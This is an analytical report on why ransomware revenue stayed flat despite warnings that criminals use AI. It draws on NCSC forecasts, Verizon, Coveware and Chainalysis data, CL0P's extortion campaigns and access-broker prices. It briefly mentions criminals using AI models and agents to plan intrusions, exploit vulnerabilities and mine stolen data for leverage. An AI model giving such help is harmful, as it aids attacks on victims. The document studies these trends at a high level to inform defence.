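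Of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited almost every day, 80% dated from before 2024. Attackers did not need AI to discover these older vulnerabilities, though it may have helped some people write or adapt exploit code.

The phishing figures are just as hard to interpret. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques that the banned Anthropic users sought help with for getting into networks, but its share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon's researchers say this may mean that AI is not making phishing against organisations more successful. But phishing's share would also stay the same if AI increased every kind of attack at the same rate. Because AI can help with both phishing and exploitation, a rise in either is weak evidence of AI's influence.

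Data from 2026 should be a better test of AI's effect on the exploitation of vulnerabilities, because AI became much better at exploiting them. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Verizon's incident records end in October 2025, too early to show the effect of such models. Coveware's second-quarter figures are recent enough and show exploitation falling, but they cover one quarter of one firm's cases. Anthropic had also not released Mythos Preview to the general public when Guru and colleagues published their study in June.

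Coveware's leading cases that quarter, including the Silent Ransom Group's attacks on law firms, relied on phone calls and impersonation. Verizon found that 6% of breaches, including a significant number of high-profile ransomware cases, began with "pretexting", its term for deception through a live conversation or a made-up scenario.

AI could help with such a call by researching the employee, drafting a script or imitating a voice. But unless someone recorded the call, investigators have little more than the employee's memory of it. People could run this kind of scam before AI could imitate a voice, so a rise in these calls would not by itself show that criminals were using AI.

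## How do analysts reconcile warnings about AI with flat ransom revenue?

Most of the warnings predict more attacks and more harm but don't forecast criminals' income, so flat revenue does not contradict them. Analysts have still offered several explanations, more than one of which can be true, for why criminals' use of AI hasn't visibly raised ransom payments. AI may have had little effect so far, victims may limit criminals' income by refusing to pay, or better defence may cancel out AI's effect. The data may also be too old to show a rise, or the gains may appear outside ransom payments.

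### What the warnings predicted

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It was less sure about ransomware, saying that AI would "likely" contribute to the threat. The NCSC gives both terms fixed probability ranges, and the range for "likely" is lower.

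The NCSC expected AI to help criminals most with deceiving people and very little with moving through a victim's network. That fits Anthropic's later study of banned accounts, in which few users sought help with that stage.

The NCSC's assessment also said that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This test is too weak, because attack counts can rise for other reasons. Claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025, but the market also split into more groups that year, and some groups claimed old victims again.

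In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It thought AI was "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected the biggest change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Fully automated advanced attacks seemed "unlikely" to the agency by 2027 because they would still need skilled people.

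By November 2026 the NCSC's warnings were more urgent. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). The agency also considered it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028.

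Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, runs ransomware research at Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. "The volume is about to increase substantially," she said at a security conference in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). She expected most of the increase to come from novices, whose attacks would be easy to block individually but could overwhelm defenders in large numbers. Halcyon's *Deconstructing Ransomware Operations* (2026) also predicted faster, fully automated ransomware campaigns that year. The NCSC had thought full automation unlikely by then, at least for advanced attacks.

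Attacks did not rise immediately. *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Halcyon counted 1,988 claimed attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 5.7% fewer than in the first. Other trackers then reported a record third quarter.

Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expects criminals to earn more. He told a conference in November 2026 that AI would transform ransomware in 2027 after a "stagnant" few years, as Coker (2026) reports in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*. One of his reasons is that AI can quickly pick out the valuable parts of stolen data, which criminals could then sell. Ransom totals would not include those sales, so McArdle could be right about income even if those totals stay flat.

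| Warning | Period | More attacks | More harm | More income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | Two years | Almost certain | Almost certain | No forecast |
| NCSC, May 2025 | To 2027 | Highly likely | Highly likely | No forecast |
| Kaiser, March 2026 | "About to" happen | Yes, mainly by novices | Yes | No forecast |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Coming months, and to 2028 | "Real prospect" of an unprecedented rise | AI malware highly likely in an attack on infrastructure | None reported |
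| McArdle, November 2026 | 2027 | Yes, with more groups | Yes | Yes |

### AI mostly speeds up known techniques

Verizon's researchers make the best-supported case that AI has changed little so far. They describe its main effect as "currently operational", according to Insurance Journal, meaning that it automates methods defenders already know how to detect. If so, attacks should look familiar, and revenue should still depend mostly on what affected it before, such as backups and police action.

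British data are consistent with this view. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. McArdle agrees about the past. He said criminals had used AI to work faster, for example by having chatbots handle the start of a negotiation, while the overall attack process stayed the same.

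But AI could still lead to many more victims by making familiar methods easier to use, since most successful attacks already rely on ordinary techniques. Verizon's researchers counted techniques, not additional attacks, so their evidence is good on whether AI has made attacks more novel but weak on whether it has made them more common. They also warned that their assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

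### Cheaper attacks, but reluctant victims

AI could also make attacks cheaper without raising income much, because victims decide whether to pay. Suppose a group attacks 100 companies and 25 of them pay. With AI it attacks 150, but the extra 50 have working backups and don't pay. Attacks rise by half, the payment rate falls from 25% to 17%, and revenue stays the same.

The 2025 figures look similar, with more claimed victims, a lower payment rate and flat revenue. Corsin Camichel's remark about attackers' "diminishing returns" describes the same pattern, though he did not mention AI.

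The best evidence that attacks are getting cheaper is the price of access to victims' networks. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* cites a finding by Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company, that the average price fell 69%, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. The report gives AI-assisted tools as one cause.

Darkweb IQ also blamed a flood of "infostealer logs", collections of passwords that malware has copied from infected computers. These logs would push prices down even without AI. The comparison also starts in early 2023, more than two years before Anthropic reported criminals using AI agents to carry out attacks. It includes only a first and a last price, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came before capable agents existed.

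The average price may also exaggerate how much cheaper useful access has become. Darkweb IQ described an oversupply of cheap access that criminals can do little with, while access that gave control of a whole company network still sold at a premium. The average would fall if brokers offered more cheap access, even if the price of valuable access stayed the same.

The number of offers didn't rise steadily either. Darkweb IQ counted 646 private offers of access in January 2025, 1,127 in June and 460 in November. If AI were producing ever more break-ins for brokers to sell, the number should have kept growing. But the fall doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because criminals who use AI to break in themselves no longer need a broker. McArdle expects AI to devalue the brokers' business for this reason.

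Access is a small expense for ransomware groups. Chainalysis traced $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, about 1.7% of the ransom payments it traced. Both totals are incomplete, and some buyers of access use it for other crimes. But if the true figures are close to these, free access would barely change ransomware profits. Cheap access matters more because it lets more people attempt attacks.

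Attacks may also have risen by less than leak sites suggest. Groups usually post the names of victims who refuse to pay, so more refusals produce more posts, as Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) of Google point out in *Ransomware Under Pressure*. The share of Coveware's clients who refused rose from 63% in 2023 to 76% in 2025. As a rough estimate, that would increase posts by about 21% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025 alone, so refusals probably explain only part of the increase.

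### CL0P's five campaigns

The CL0P group's mass data thefts show how income can change when criminals suddenly reach many more victims. In each campaign, the group exploited a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw with no fix available) and used stolen data for extortion, without encryption. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid. The last column below is calculated from those estimates.

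| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | About 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | No figure given | Unknown |

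These estimates are based on Coveware's own cases, so some victims of the Cleo campaign may have paid without its knowledge, but the decline is still too large to dismiss.

The Oracle campaign is the most informative because two easy explanations for the decline don't apply to it. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken, and the Cleo data were not very sensitive. Coveware says many victims would have paid in 2021 under the conditions of the Oracle campaign, where they generally couldn't tell what CL0P had taken and the data were often sensitive. But in 2025, the campaign had one of the lowest levels of payment and negotiation of any CL0P campaign.

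Coveware's explanation is that companies now understand how little paying a ransom gets them. Criminals may keep the data anyway, and paying doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach.

CL0P reportedly bought its Accellion exploit on a market where it traded for a few hundred thousand dollars. AI that finds vulnerabilities could give many other criminals the same reach for much less money. But most of them would earn little from it if their victims behave like the Oracle victims.

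The comparison has limits, though. Encryption puts more pressure on a victim than a threat to publish data, and Coveware expects some criminals to return to it. The Silent Ransom Group also collected very large payments in 2026 by stealing data from a few carefully chosen law firms.

AI might help other groups choose victims and threats with similar care. The ransomware service BERT allegedly uses AI to search stolen data for ways to pressure a victim, according to Sadayappan and colleagues. If such tools work, they would raise the payment rate, and victims' reluctance to pay would limit income less.

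### Better defence could hide AI's effect

Ransom revenue may have stayed flat because better security and policing reduced criminals' income by about as much as AI raised it.

Sadayappan and colleagues support the part of this argument about better defenses. They conclude that ransomware is becoming less profitable, and attribute this to better security, easier recovery, police operations and conflict among the criminals themselves. They cite figures from the security company Unit 42 showing that nearly half of ransomware victims restored their data from backups in 2024, up from about 28% in 2023 and 11% in 2022. They do not estimate how much criminals would have earned if victims' defenses had not improved, or whether AI would have raised that amount.

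Revenue totals cannot fill this gap. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2025 was 8% below its revised estimate for 2024. That fall could have happened in at least three ways:

- AI had no effect, and better defence cut revenue by 8%.
- AI raised revenue by 30%, and better defence cut it by 29% (1.30 × 0.71 = 0.92).
- AI doubled revenue, and better defence cut it by 54% (2 × 0.46 = 0.92).

All three produce the same total, so analysts can't tell from the total which one happened. The payment rate doesn't help either, because it had been falling since 2019, long before criminals could have used today's AI. That suggests defence was improving anyway. Better defence could be hiding an effect of AI, but the falling rate isn't evidence that it is.

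The same argument could also explain almost any result. A fall in revenue would mean that defences improved faster than AI helped attackers, and a rise would mean the opposite. To be useful, the argument needs a measure of at least one of these effects that doesn't depend on revenue.

Defenders use AI too, which makes its overall effect on cybercrime harder to define. The NCSC predicted in 2024 that AI in security products would offset some of the threat. The British government has since used AI to search its own networks for weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that a project planned as a four-week trial found hundreds of potential problems. AI could therefore help attackers but, by also helping defenders, lower attackers' income overall.

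### The strongest models came after most of the data

The incidents in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* all predate Claude Mythos Preview and the other powerful models of 2026. TechTarget notes that the next editions could therefore show attackers exploiting even more vulnerabilities. Verizon's researchers wrote that they had seen early signs in 2026 that AI was getting better at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks.

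Criminals' interest in AI grew around that time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that Halcyon's researchers found 38 posts about AI tools on criminal forums, markets and Telegram channels in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. These counts include advertising and discussion, and one seller can post many times, so they don't show how many criminals bought the tools or whether the tools worked.

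Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that he had become less sceptical about AI's importance over the past year, according to Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026). But he also called it a time of "maximum uncertainty".

The newer evidence does not yet show the expected jump. By November 2026, software companies were fixing vulnerabilities unusually fast, with more than a thousand fixed in the Linux kernel in one month. Yet Martin reports that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may be fixing flaws before criminals can use them, or the attacks may come later, since many organisations are slow to install fixes.

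The age of the data also can't explain why revenue was flat in 2025, because Chainalysis's total covers that whole year, when criminals were already using AI. Either the AI of 2025 did not raise ransom income much, or something else cancelled out its effect. The NCSC's first forecast covered the two years to January 2026. Claimed attacks rose over that period, as the NCSC predicted, but nobody has shown how much of the rise came from AI.

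For 2026 itself, Coveware's average payments rose, but a few very large payments could account for the increase.

### Gains outside ransom payments

Criminals may be earning more from AI through fraud than through ransomware. In January 2024, James Babbage of the UK's National Crime Agency said fraud was "particularly likely to be affected" by AI, in a statement that the NCSC published with its first assessment. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion in 2025, about 21 times its total for ransomware payments.

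There are good reasons to expect AI to help fraudsters more than ransomware groups. Scams depend on persuading people, which language models and voice cloning can directly help with. Scam victims also can't use backups to recover money they have sent, as ransomware victims can to restore encrypted files.

The tools are also cheap. Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026) describes a fake video service that costs about $800 and an automated call centre that costs up to $7 per thousand calls. The call centre's sellers claim it can handle 120 calls at once in more than 25 languages.

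But the $17 billion covers scams with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI added. Fraudsters could already steal large sums before these tools existed. To support the argument, the data would have to show that scams using AI earn more than similar scams without it, or that they account for a growing share of losses.

Some ransomware developers may also earn money without collecting a ransom. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told The Record that they can charge other criminals a subscription. Subscriptions could explain higher income for developers, but only for a while, because most customers will stop paying if their attacks don't earn anything.

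Victims can also lose much more than criminals gain. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from the 2025 attack, according to Constantin. The £1.9 billion estimate also includes harm to the wider economy. The NCSC said the attack contributed to slow UK growth of 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025.

However, a large loss is not evidence that the attackers used AI. When a carmaker has to stop production, the cost depends mainly on how long the factories stay closed, regardless of whether the attackers used an AI agent or a stolen password.

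Kaiser gave a clearer example of AI causing damage without income. Halcyon investigated a group that used AI to build each part of a ransomware attack but joined the parts badly. The group forgot to include a way to decrypt the files, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A victim could lose its data and would have no good reason to pay. If AI brings in many inexperienced criminals who make mistakes like this, attacks and damage could rise while ransom revenue stays flat.

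### Who benefits from each explanation

Companies on both sides have something to sell. Halcyon and TrendAI sell protection, so warnings about AI help their business. Reassuring explanations can be good for business too. Coveware says prepared victims don't need to pay, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software. Chainalysis credits police action with holding payments down and sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Google credits better security and sells security services.

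The NCSC has no product to sell, but it issued its November 2026 warning as the government was putting new money into cyber defence, including £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in national infrastructure.

The figures can be accurate despite these interests, but readers have reason to give more weight to findings that don't help the company publishing them, such as Halcyon's report that the number of claimed attacks fell in the second quarter of 2026.
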